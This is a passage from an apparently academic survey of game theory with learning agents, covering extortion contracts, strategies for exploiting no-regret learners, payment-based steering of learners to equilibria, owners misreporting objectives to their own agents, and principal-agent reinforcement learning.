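Whether the offer failed also depends on what the outsider wanted. In one interpretation that Ramírez and colleagues suggest, Row is a car industry choosing how many petrol vehicles to produce, and the outsider is a government. The industry can pay a tax or accept a subsidy for producing fewer. Backward induction predicts that it pays the tax and keeps production high. The learning agents instead end up with low production and low consumption, for a subsidy of 2. A government that cares mainly about pollution might be happy with that result.

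### Why Row learns to refuse

Ramírez and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that refusing and playing T gives Row the highest average payoff across Column's four plans, 8.5, compared with 4.5 for paying and playing B. But these averages apply only while Column uses all four plans equally often. Column does better by playing R after a payment and L after a refusal, and against that plan Row gets 7 by paying and 6 by refusing. An explanation therefore has to show why Row stops paying before Column has learned to respond this way.

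A simplified version of the game makes this easier to follow. Row never does well by paying and playing T, or by refusing and playing B, so we can drop both plans. Let $x$ be the probability that Row pays, $p$ the probability that Column plays L after a payment, and $q$ the probability that Column plays L after a refusal. Row earns $7-5p$ by paying and $11-5q$ by refusing. After a payment, L costs Column 4 compared with R, and after a refusal it gains Column 1. The replicator equations are then

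$$\dot{x}=x(1-x)\,[5(q-p)-4],\qquad \dot{p}=-4x\,p(1-p),\qquad \dot{q}=(1-x)\,q(1-q).$$

The 4 in the first equation is what Row gains by refusing if Column responds to both answers the same way. Row saves the fee of 3 and collects 2 from the outsider, but gives up 1 by playing T instead of B. Column playing L lowers Row's payoff by 5, so paying is better only if it makes Column much less likely to play L, with $q-p$ above 0.8.

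If Column initially responds to both answers in the same way, Row therefore first learns that refusing gives it a higher payoff. Column can learn to play R after a payment only when Row makes one, so it learns this more slowly as Row pays less often. The same problem arises at any unreached node, but here Row's own learning leads it away from the node it would benefit from reaching.

### The starting point decides

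The table shows the paths the three equations produce from two starting points. Column starts by choosing L half the time in both. Row starts by paying half the time in the first and 80% of the time in the second.

| Time | $x$ from 0.5 | $p$ | $q$ | $x$ from 0.8 | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **1** | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
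| **2.5** | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| **5** | below 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| **10** | below 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.98 | below 0.01 | 0.99 |

From an even start, Row has almost stopped paying by time 1. Column then gets almost no further practice at responding to payments, so $p$ stays near 0.28. Even when Column always plays L after a refusal, $q-p$ is only 0.72. Row would get about 5.6 by paying and gets 6 by refusing, so it keeps refusing.

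From the second starting point, Row also moves towards refusal at first, and its probability of paying falls to about 0.11. But Row pays often enough along the way for Column to learn to respond with R. Once $q-p$ exceeds 0.8, paying becomes the better choice and Row returns to it. The outsider eventually collects the fee of 3 almost every time, although at time 2.5 the offer would have looked like a failure.

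When Column starts with an even mix of its actions, Row learns to refuse if its initial probability of paying is below a threshold somewhere between 56% and 58%. Above that threshold, play reaches the subgame perfect equilibrium.

The full simulation also includes Row's two inferior plans, which early on push the outcome further towards refusal. Row sometimes plays T after paying, which makes L a better response and slows Column's move towards R. Row also sometimes plays B after refusing, which initially teaches Column to play R after refusals and so makes refusing even more attractive to Row.

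So the simulations support only the conclusion that learners refuse this offer when they start with no preference between their plans. That is a natural way to start a simulation, but an agent that has dealt with similar offers before, or that copies its initial behaviour from people, could start out preferring one plan.

### Occasional mistakes

Row's refusal, once established, is not stable in the usual sense, although Ramírez and colleagues describe the result as another case in which backward induction fails to predict evolutionarily stable strategies.

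*Preference graphs* (2025) reports a theorem that, under the replicator dynamics, a set containing some of each player's strategies is asymptotically stable if and only if no player can switch to a strategy outside the set without losing. Asymptotic stability means that play stays close to the set and returns to it after any small enough disturbance. By this test, neither Row always refusing nor Row always paying is asymptotically stable. Once Row always refuses, Column can change its response to payments without losing, and if that response shifts far enough towards R, Row gains by paying. Once Row always pays, Column can change its response to refusals without losing, and if that response shifts far enough towards R, Row gains by refusing.

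Row's occasional mistakes, though, undermine the refusal outcome and reinforce the SPE. If Row usually refuses, each accidental payment teaches Column to respond with R, which makes paying more attractive. If Row usually pays, each accidental refusal teaches Column to respond with L, which makes refusing less attractive. Column's mistakes can counteract this effect by pulling $p$ and $q$ back towards one half.

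To compare these forces, suppose that Row adopts a random choice at a small rate $\delta_R$ and Column at a small rate $\delta_C$, as in the noisy ultimatum game of Gale and colleagues. When Row almost always refuses, $p$ stops changing where

$$\frac{\delta_C}{\delta_R}=\frac{2p(1-p)}{(5p-1)\left(\tfrac12-p\right)}.$$

For $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5, the right-hand side has a minimum of 4, at $p=1/3$. So Row's refusal can last only if Column is more than four times as noisy as Row. With equal noise, $p$ eventually falls below 0.2 and Row starts to pay. The payment outcome can last at any ratio of the two noise levels if the noise is small enough.

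An outsider willing to wait might therefore still collect the fee. But the wait gets longer as the noise gets smaller, and the outsider loses 2 in almost every round until then.

### Two matches that prove less than they seem to

In the third and fourth scenarios, the agents learn the outcome that backward induction predicts. They follow the same rule as before, but the offers make Column's learning push Row toward that outcome. The match is therefore not evidence that the agents have partly learned to reason backwards.

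With Row's counter-offer, Row earns $9-3q$ by refusing, and Column now does better with R than with L after a refusal. The equations for $x$ and $q$ become

$$\dot{x}=x(1-x)\,[3q-5p-2],\qquad \dot{q}=-(1-x)\,q(1-q).$$

If Column starts evenly, $q$ is at most one half and can only fall. The bracket is therefore always negative, and Row moves towards refusal no matter how often it paid at first. The same holds with the second manipulator, because the bracket is still $5(q-p)-4$ and $q$ again only falls.

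A different starting point for Column can still produce the wrong outcome. Ramírez and colleagues note that paying remains part of a Nash equilibrium in both of these scenarios. In that equilibrium, Row pays because Column would play L after a refusal, even though playing L would now lower Column's payoff by 1. Suppose that, in the counter-offer scenario, Row starts by paying 90% of the time, and Column starts by playing R after 90% of payments and L after 90% of refusals. Row then learns to pay every time, so the outsider gets the fee even though the counter-offer should have defeated the scheme. Refusals become so rare that $q$ falls only to about 0.88. At that value, refusing would earn Row about 6.4, compared with 7 from paying.

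### Should the first manipulator pay the second?

Ramírez and colleagues point out that the fourth scenario leads to a paradox, but they only partly work through it. The second manipulator's threat matters only because the first manipulator stands to earn 3 from Row. If Row is a learner who refuses anyway, the first manipulator has no profit to protect.

The simulations in the second and fourth scenarios are enough to work out what the first manipulator should do:

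| First manipulator's choice | If Row and Column reason backwards | If they learn as in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay the second 2** | First 1, second 2 | First −4, second 2 |
| **Refuse** | First −2, second −2 | First −2, second −2 |

If Row and Column are learners, the first manipulator loses 4 if it pays the second manipulator (2 to the second manipulator and 2 to Row), but only the 2 to Row if it refuses. So it should refuse, and the second manipulator then has to pay Column 2 and gets nothing in return.

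Ramírez and colleagues conclude from the fourth simulation that the second manipulator's threat is credible and effectively forces the first manipulator to pay. The simulation confirms that Row refuses if the first manipulator doesn't pay. But it can't show that the first manipulator should pay, because that depends on what Row does if the first manipulator does pay, which is the second scenario. Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge that the second manipulator's intervention makes little sense if Row was going to refuse anyway.

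Both manipulators lose 2 in this case. Row gets 11 and Column gets 15, each player's best result in the four scenarios, and neither had to understand the contracts to benefit from them.

### Low regret does not settle the matter

The regret guarantee does not help Row find the better outcome, because regret is measured with Column's behaviour held fixed. Row has no regret in either case. When play settles on refusal with $p$ at 0.28, paying would earn Row only 5.6, and when it settles on payment with $q$ near 1, refusing would earn about 6 instead of 7.

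*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that no-regret play is compatible with any Nash equilibrium. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so an outsider who knows only that both agents have low regret can't tell whether to expect 3 or −2.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a different, local measure of regret, defined for each recent history of play. It shows that players with bounded-memory strategies reach an approximate SPE of a repeated game if they keep this regret low. But the agents that Ramírez and colleagues simulated do not minimise this kind of regret.

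Their agents may not even be no-regret learners in the ordinary sense. The guarantee of Arora and colleagues does not cover payoffs as large as Column's, which go up to 17 in the first scenario. Dividing the payoffs by 17 would bring them into the permitted range, but the learning rate would then have to be 8.5 to produce the same updates, far above the limit of one half. Rescaling the payoffs and keeping the rate at 0.5 would not be enough either. With a fixed rate, the bound on average regret never falls below a fixed fraction of the average size of the best plan's payoffs, and at a rate of 0.5 that fraction is one half. To guarantee that average regret vanishes, the rate has to be smaller in longer runs.

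Large steps also make early luck important. Suppose Column plays L after a payment and R after a refusal. Row then multiplies its weight on paying and playing B by 2, and its weight on refusing and playing T by 6.5. If Column instead plays R after a payment and L after a refusal, the factors are 4.5 and 4. It takes ten rounds of the second kind to offset one of the first. A few unlucky early draws could therefore end Row's payments before Column has had much chance to learn.

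The step size can't be the main reason for Row's refusal, because the replicator equations have no steps and lead to the same result. But the step size could change which starting points lead to which outcome. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) examines several step-by-step models whose limit is the replicator equation, and contrasts convergence with instability and chaos. It is reassuring that the two methods agree in these four scenarios, but this doesn't guarantee that they agree elsewhere.

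### From one game to others

All four simulations use the same base game, with a fee of 3 and a threatened payment of 2. Other terms can reverse the result. If the fee is $c_1$ and the threatened payment $c_2$, paying is better for Row when

$$q-p>\frac{c_1+c_2-1}{5}.$$

With a fee of 1 and a threatened payment of 1.2, the right-hand side is 0.24 instead of 0.8. From an even start in the simplified game, the probability that Row pays then dips only to about 0.44 before rising to 1. The largest fee that backward induction allows is almost 5, so an outsider who trusted it would be tempted to ask for far more than these learners would pay. (The outsider in the simulations never adjusts the offer, whereas a real one could respond to what Row has learned.)

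No replication of the simulations appears to have been published, but four of the five researchers have extended the static theory. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) identifies which games are vulnerable to such offers. If the outsider takes the fee from one player and threatens to pay that same player, about 17% of all 2×2 games are vulnerable. The player must have a dominant strategy, the co-player must not, and the player's best and worst outcomes must be in opposite corners of the payoff table. If the outsider can threaten to pay the co-player instead, 56% of 2×2 games are vulnerable. Games in which both players get their favourite outcome are the most vulnerable, because either player would pay to keep it.

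Under the conditions in the 2025 follow-up, the threat works in games of the first kind only if the promised payment makes the rewarded action better for the player against both of the co-player's actions. So if the co-player would respond to payment and refusal in the same way, refusing and taking the reward always beats paying the fee. Learners who start evenly will therefore begin by moving towards refusal in all these games. Whether they turn back depends on how fast the co-player learns to treat the two answers differently. In the follow-up's main example, with a fee of 2 and a threatened payment of 3, paying is better only if $q-p$ exceeds 0.75.

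The follow-up contains no learning simulations. It acknowledges the results may differ if players have bounded rationality, social preferences or incomplete information, and leaves counter-offers and competing extortionists for later work.

Another problem is that the contract is a single offer about a single game, but Row needs many rounds to learn how to answer it. The simulations therefore describe either an outsider who renews the same offer every round and loses 2 each time Row refuses, or a player who has learned from many similar offers in the past. Ramírez and colleagues say their model extends naturally to repeated games with a fixed contract, but an outsider losing money every round would presumably want to stop.

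Contracts that reward actions directly are much easier for learners. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study no-regret agents that can pay each other after every round, under rules their users fix in advance. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma in which, without payments, both agents learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. If the first agent pays the second slightly more than 1/3 whenever the second cooperates, cooperation becomes dominant for the second. The first still does best by defecting and earns almost 5/3 after the payment, while the second earns slightly more than 1/3.

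This contract works on any pair of no-regret learners because it leaves them only one outcome to reach. The second agent receives the reward each time it cooperates, so it never has to predict how the first would react to a choice it rarely makes. The outsider's offer to Row depends on Row comparing two of Column's responses, and Row can learn in a way that stops it from seeing one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma the payer has to pay every round, whereas the outsider profits only if it doesn't have to pay the promised money.

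## Can an outsider who understands the learners steer or exploit them?

The outsider in those simulations always makes the same offer. A party that knows how a learner updates can do much better, and may not need a contract.

Suppose player 1 in the two-move tree is a no-regret learner and player 2 knows this. Player 2 can fight every time player 1 continues, although threatening to do so would be an empty threat in a single game. Player 1 then learns to stop, and player 2 gets 2 per round instead of the 1 it would get under backward induction. Each fight lowers player 2's payoff by 1, but fights become rarer, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

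Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version of this. The strategic party, which they call the optimiser, can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner with no weakly dominated strategies. The Stackelberg value is the payoff from the optimiser's best possible commitment. The optimiser plays this commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner whose average regret vanishes can choose other replies only in a vanishing share of rounds.

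This can hurt the learner, as in the two-move tree, where player 1 gets 1 instead of 2. It can also help, for example when both players want to coordinate and one makes itself predictable.

### Earning more than a commitment would

Many common learning rules, including the usual versions of multiplicative weights, are mean-based, which means that learners using them almost always choose a strategy whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. An optimiser can exploit this reliance on past payoffs. The example below is from Deng and colleagues, with 0.1 in place of a small number that depends on the learner's precision. The optimiser picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

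| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gets 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0. So its Stackelberg value is 0.

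Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left then loses 1 per round, so Right overtakes it after 50 rounds. Middle gains 1 per round but takes the whole second half to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about the last 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns about 900 in total, or 0.9 per round.

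The learner's total payoff is 0, and no single column would have given it more, so its regret is zero. Yet Middle would have given it 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this because the learner is compared only with using Middle in every round, including the first 500.

Swap regret catches it. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each strategy, wherever it used that strategy, with a substitute of its choice:

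$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\pi(s_t))-u_t(s_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a substitute to every strategy. Here, replacing Right with Middle gives a swap regret of 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, the optimiser can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. This is because Right must have been close to a best reply to the optimiser's average behaviour in the rounds when the learner played it, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimiser therefore did no better in those rounds than it could have done with a commitment, and the same is true for every other column.

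A learner with only two strategies gets this protection automatically, because low regret then implies low swap regret. Row and Column each have four plans in the contract game, so they don't get it automatically.

### How far the protection goes

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning rule without it, there is some game in which an optimiser can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the optimiser's best long-run plan against a learner with low swap regret is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The optimiser can't exploit such a learner's memory, but it can still influence the learner through commitment. For example, player 2 can still train the learner to stop in the two-move tree.

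Low swap regret may make the commitment easier to find. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games where an optimiser needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against a particular mean-based learner, but can find it efficiently against a learner with no swap regret. The mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so each new test of its preferences has to last longer than the one before.

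Exploiting a mean-based learner as fully as possible is difficult too. Deng and colleagues describe the task as steering the learner's running totals through a space with one dimension per strategy, but left open how to find the best route. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that planning the whole sequence against a known learner is computationally hard, whereas computing the best fixed commitment in a two-player payoff table is easy. This hardness gives the learner only limited protection, since the optimiser in the example above needed just one switch.

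Low swap regret does not fully protect learners, and its limits matter for contracts. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that learners in game trees need stronger conditions. Even in simple games, the optimiser's advantage can disappear very slowly. Several learners can also be exploited together even when each has low swap regret. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match the optimiser's action, while the optimiser wants them to choose different actions. Both learners see the same history and so use the same probabilities, but they draw their actions independently. They are most likely to choose different actions when those probabilities are even, and the optimiser exploits this by alternating between its two actions.

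A learner that can run out of money cannot guarantee low regret. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) still gives a rule that keeps an optimiser from earning more than a version of the Stackelberg value adapted to budgets.

### Steering with promises that rarely come due

An outsider who has no moves in the game can still influence learners by paying them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study a mediator who wants players to reach a particular Nash equilibrium. The mediator knows the game but nothing about the learning rules except a bound on the players' regret.

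Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the target equilibrium involves no randomisation. The mediator promises each player who uses their target strategy a small bonus $\alpha$ if everyone else does the same, and $1+\alpha$ if anyone else does not. The target strategy is then better than any other by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do. (This is the free implementation of Monderer and Tennenholtz plus a small bonus, which makes the preference strict.)

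The large promise costs little because the mediator owes it only when someone deviates, and the promise makes deviations rare. If the players' average regrets add up to $\varepsilon$, someone deviates in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of rounds, and the average payment to each player is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$. A larger bonus $\alpha$ speeds up learning but costs more in every round, and $\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ balances the two effects. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, players deviate in at most 1% of rounds and each receives at most 0.02 per round on average. The deviation rate and the average payment both go to zero as the game gets longer.

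The total payment still has to grow without limit for the method to work on every no-regret learner. Suppose two players can coordinate on A or on B, and the mediator wants B. The players could stay at A whenever the promised payments leave it an equilibrium, and otherwise do something that costs the mediator more than half a unit. If the mediator's total budget were 100, this could happen fewer than 200 times, and the players would stay at A in every other round.

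Some learners may be much cheaper to steer. In the simplified contract game, Row stopped paying the fee of 3 before Column had learned to respond differently to payment and refusal. The outsider could add two promises: 5 to Row if Row pays and Column then plays L, and 5 to Column if Row refuses and Column then plays L. The first would make paying worth 7 to Row whatever Column does. The second would raise Column's gain from playing L after a refusal from 1 to 6, so Column would learn that response six times as fast at any given rate of refusal.

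When the replicator equations start from the same even probabilities that previously led to refusal, Row's probability of paying now dips to about 43% and then rises to 1. Column learns to answer payments with R. In the long run, the outsider collects the fee of 3 almost every time and rarely owes anything on either promise.

Row gets 7 instead of 6, and Column gets 10 instead of 14. Zhang and colleagues present steering mainly as a way to reach good equilibria, but an extortionist can use the method equally well.

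### Game trees and limited observation

In a game tree, the mediator may see only the path that play takes. If it could see full strategies, including choices at unreached nodes, promised payments below a fixed cap would be enough to steer the players, and deviations and average payments would vanish as quickly as in simple games. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the mediator sees only the path, no cap on individual payments works for every game.

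The example is a version of the stag hunt, in which hunting stag is worthwhile only if everyone does it. Each of $n$ players chooses stag or hare without knowing which of two situations they are in. Usually, a single player hunts alone and gets 0.5 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. Occasionally, the players choose in turn, and everyone gets 1 if all choose stag but nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

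To move players from hare to stag, the mediator could reward stag when a player hunts alone. But players also hunt alone in the good equilibrium, so the mediator would have to keep paying forever. It could instead reward a player who starts a group hunt that the next player abandons. This never happens once everyone chooses stag, so the mediator would eventually pay nothing. But while everyone still chooses hare, a player who tried stag would collect this reward so rarely that it must exceed $n/2$ to persuade them.

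Steering by paths therefore requires promised payments that grow with the length of the game. The mediator pays a small bonus if everyone follows the target. If anyone deviates, it pays a large sum to each player who followed the target. This method works but is slow. With typical regret bounds, halving the guaranteed limit on average payments takes about 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when the mediator sees full strategies.

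Steering also guarantees only that players follow the target path. They may still make bad choices at nodes off that path, so steering them to the outcome of an SPE doesn't teach them the SPE itself.

Promises alone are not enough to reach some targets. If the target equilibrium is mixed, the mediator may also have to recommend actions privately to the players. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the target isn't an equilibrium, the mediator may have to keep paying at least a constant amount per round.

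### Finding out what the players want

The optimiser and the mediator discussed so far both know the learners' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an outsider can infer those payoffs.

An outsider can offer different payments for an action to find the smallest one that makes a player choose it. This works if the player always picks the currently best action, but it can fail if the player's choices also depend on past payoffs. Suppose A is worth 0.3 more than B to a learner who picks the action with the highest total so far. The outsider offers 0.5 for B for 100 rounds, which gives B a lead of 20, then cuts the offer to 0.25. B is now worth less than A, but its lead shrinks by only 0.05 per round, so the learner keeps choosing B for another 400 rounds.

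Zhang and colleagues instead have the outsider play against the learner. After each round, the outsider slightly lowers the payment for the action the learner just chose and raises the payments for the others. Because the learner looks for the most rewarding action, the payments on average cancel its preferences. In this example, the payment for A averages about 0.3 less than the payment for B.

With several players, the outsider pays all but one of them to keep their actions fixed and measures the remaining player's preferences. It uses private signals to keep earlier rounds from distorting the measurement. This works only if the players have low regret for each signal separately.

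Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The number of rounds also grows polynomially with the number of action combinations, which is already 1,024 for ten players with two actions each. With several players, the total payment is roughly proportional to the number of rounds. The outsider can treat this payment as an initial investment, because once it knows the game well enough, it can steer the learners. Over a long enough period, its average profit approaches the most it could have guaranteed against no-regret learners if it had known their payoffs from the start.

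Yorulmaz and Başar extend this approach to game trees in which players lack some information. Their outsider pays the other players to follow prescribed strategies that repeatedly lead play to the node being studied, then counts how often the player there chooses each action.

These methods reveal only how a player ranks its own actions, given what the others do. In the Row and Column game, the outsider would learn that Row prefers B to T by 1, but not that Column's choice of L lowers Row's payoff by 5, because Row's behavior in that game doesn't depend on that loss. The loss makes the threat work and limits the fee. To discover it, the outsider would have to study the larger game, in which Row also decides whether to pay.

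### Owners who mislead their own agents

A learner's owner can be strategic too. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies owners who tell their agents what to maximise and then leave them to play. An agent responds well to the others' behaviour but ignores how its own behaviour changes theirs. The owner can correct for this by giving the agent a false objective.

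In the phone-maker example from game mining, Anonymous's owner can get the effect of the miner's contract without paying a miner, by lying to its own agent about payoffs. When the agents are given the true payoffs, high output is always better for Anonymous, so both companies' agents learn to choose it, and Anonymous earns $1 million. Suppose the owner tells Anonymous's agent that low output against Brandname's high output earns $10 million, when it really earns nothing. The game the agents now face has one equilibrium, in which Anonymous chooses high output two-thirds of the time and Brandname does so 10% of the time. If both agents have vanishing regret, their average play approaches this equilibrium. Anonymous then really earns about $1.57 million, and a bigger lie would bring it closer to its Stackelberg value of $1.67 million. Brandname's earnings fall from $500,000 to about $333,000.

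Kolumbus and Nisan prove that whenever a player has a dominant strategy and its Stackelberg outcome differs from the equilibrium, that player's owner can gain from some misreport, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. The other owner doesn't always lose. In one of the paper's examples, both owners misreport and both do better than if they had told the truth.

In another example, both owners end up worse off. Two firms use agents to choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2. If both owners report their costs truthfully, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one owner reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and its firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival's owner has the same incentive. When each owner makes the best report it can given the other's, both report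 2/5, and each firm produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

Owners can sometimes gain by misreporting their values to their own learning agents, even in an auction where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly can do no better than bid their true value. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) simulates learning agents with values of 1 and 0.5. The high-value agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27 on average. The other agent earns nothing from any losing bid, so nothing pushes its bids up to 0.5, much as nothing corrects behaviour at a node that play never reaches. An owner whose value is slightly below its rival's can therefore gain by exaggerating that value to its agent, which may then win at a price below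 the true value. In first-price auctions, where people normally bid below their values, the paper reports that owners do best to tell their agents the truth.

### Payments between learners

Owners can also let their agents pay each other. Kolumbus and colleagues, whose prisoner's dilemma contract worked on any no-regret learners, show that in many games at least one owner gains by introducing payments when nobody else uses them. They also prove that in two-player games, if each owner chooses the best payment rule given the other's, neither is worse off than without payments.

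If Row's owner doesn't respond, Column's bribe for playing T would leave Row with about 5 instead of 10. The owner could cancel the bribe's effect by promising Column a payment of 2 whenever Row plays T.

These agreements can also hurt people outside them. In a second-price auction, the highest-value bidder can have its agent promise the other bidders an enormous payment if it bids anything except its true value, and also promise them a tiny payment for bidding zero. The agent learns to bid its true value, the others learn to bid zero, and the seller's revenue vanishes. The enormous payment works like the penalty that player 2 attached to yielding, and the agent almost never has to pay it.

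In first-price auctions, the effect is smaller but still large. Suppose the bidders' values are 1 and 0.5. Without payments, mean-based agents settle on a price of about 0.5, which leaves the first bidder with 0.5 and the second with nothing. The first bidder does best by paying the second 0.25 for each bid of zero. According to Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas, the bidders then earn about 0.56 and 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls to about 0.10. The second bidder also wins about 18% of the time despite valuing the item less, so the total value falls from 1 to about 0.91.

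Payments raise total welfare more reliably when everyone affected can pay. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies two learners, one of whom affects the other's payoff. Suppose a factory earns 10 from a dirty process and 7 from a clean one, and the dirty process costs its neighbour 5. Without payments, the factory learns to use the dirty process, for a total of 5. If the neighbour pays slightly more than 3 for the clean process, the factory does better by switching, and the total rises to 7. Scheid and colleagues prove that ordinary learning without payments keeps falling short of the best total, and that payments close the gap in the long run even though neither side initially knows its own payoffs.

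In Scheid and colleagues' model, the neighbour finds the smallest sufficient payment by binary search, holding each offer fixed for a long batch of rounds. This kind of search fails against learners with long memories, so they assume that the factory has low regret within each batch, not just over the whole game. Some standard learning rules meet this condition when adapted to payments. The neighbour can't learn faster than the factory, and in the worked-out case its average loss from learning falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds.

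The neighbour captures nearly all of the gain, because it pays the factory only just enough to switch. That gives the factory's owner a reason to lie to its own agent. If the owner tells the agent that the clean process earns 5.1 instead of 7, the neighbour's search will arrive at a payment of about 4.9. The neighbour will still pay, because pollution would cost it 5, and the owner will earn almost 12 instead of about 10. But if the owner makes the clean process look more than 5 worse than the dirty one, the neighbour will pay nothing.

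## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn the equilibria of games with contracts?

In Scheid and colleagues' example, the factory faces the same choice in every round. Many tasks involve a sequence of different situations, or states, and each action affects which states come later. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train agents for such tasks. An agent tries actions, observes the rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many methods learn the policy by estimating each action's value, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

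Independent learners have trouble evaluating contracts, because a contract's value depends on how agents would behave under it, and they learn that only while it is in force. Researchers have therefore often trained agents to respond to contracts before anyone learns which contracts to offer. This order builds backward induction into the training, so reaching an SPE this way is little evidence of what independent learners would do.

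### Paying an agent at every step

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who offers an agent a new contract in every state. The agent sees the contract and then chooses an action. The principal sees only the action's outcome and pays the agent the amount the contract promised for that outcome, which can't be negative. The outcome also determines the next state.

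Their example has two steps. At each step, the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it makes an effort, which costs it 0.8, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. To get effort at the last step, the principal has to pay 1 for a success. Effort then earns the agent 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average, the same as no effort, and the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour. The agent expects this 0.1 whether or not the first step succeeds, so the principal has to pay 1 for a success there too. Over both steps, the principal earns 1 on average and the agent 0.2.

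A principal that could commit in advance would earn slightly more. It could announce that it will pay nothing at the last step if the first step fails. This would give the agent an extra reason to succeed at the first step, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough, and the principal would earn 1.04. But if the first step failed through bad luck, the principal would have to refuse a contract that would benefit both it and the agent. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for the SPE, which rules out such threats.

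Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy for the principal, such as never paying.
2. Find the agent's best response to every contract it could receive in every state, assuming that the principal will follow its current policy in later states.
3. Find the principal's best policy given those responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The first pass gives the right responses and contracts at the last step because nothing comes after it. In the second pass, the agent has correct expectations about the last step, so the choices one step earlier also become correct. If the steps are numbered from 0 to $T$, the algorithm reaches an SPE in at most $T+1$ passes.

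For example, suppose we change the game so that a success at the last step is worthless to the principal if the first step failed. In the first pass, the agent expects no later payments, so the principal offers 1 for a success at the first step. In the second pass, the agent knows that this success also leads to 0.1 in later payments, so the principal cuts the offer to 0.9.

The proof assumes that both sides optimise exactly and that the game has a fixed end. Its most important assumption is that the agent works out its response to every possible contract, including those the principal would never offer, which removes the problem of unreached nodes.

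If the game has no fixed end, the algorithm can cycle forever. In one of Ivanov and colleagues' examples, the principal first pays nothing, then calculates that 1.25 would be enough to induce effort in a certain state. But the agent sometimes collects this payment without effort, which makes the state more attractive. Because a success would take the agent out of that state, the agent now requires about 1.65 to make the effort. A success is worth only 1.5 to the principal, so the principal goes back to paying nothing and the cycle repeats.

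### What the deep-learning version achieved

Ivanov and colleagues also trained neural networks to estimate the values. They tested a single agent on randomly generated trees with 1,023 states, and updated the principal and the agent simultaneously instead of in turn. The principal earned within about 2% of its SPE payoff, although it tried to induce the right action in only about 90% of states. The mistakes were probably in states that were rarely reached or where the choice mattered little.

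The principal and agent were updated simultaneously, but the training procedure solved much of the strategic problem for them. The principal used the agent's own value estimates to calculate the smallest sufficient payment, and the agent took whatever action the principal recommended. For the test, the researchers replaced the trained agent with one that calculated exact best responses. The result shows that the principal learned nearly optimal contracts, but not that two independent learners would find them.

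The Coin Game was a harder test. Two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7×7 grid for 50 steps, and each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Selfish agents take each other's coins. The principal tries to maximise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible.

After training the principal, the researchers froze its policy and trained new agents from scratch, each learning separately. These agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states and came close to the highest possible total reward. The payments were just over 30% of that total. Spending the same budget on a fixed bonus proportional to rewards worked much worse.

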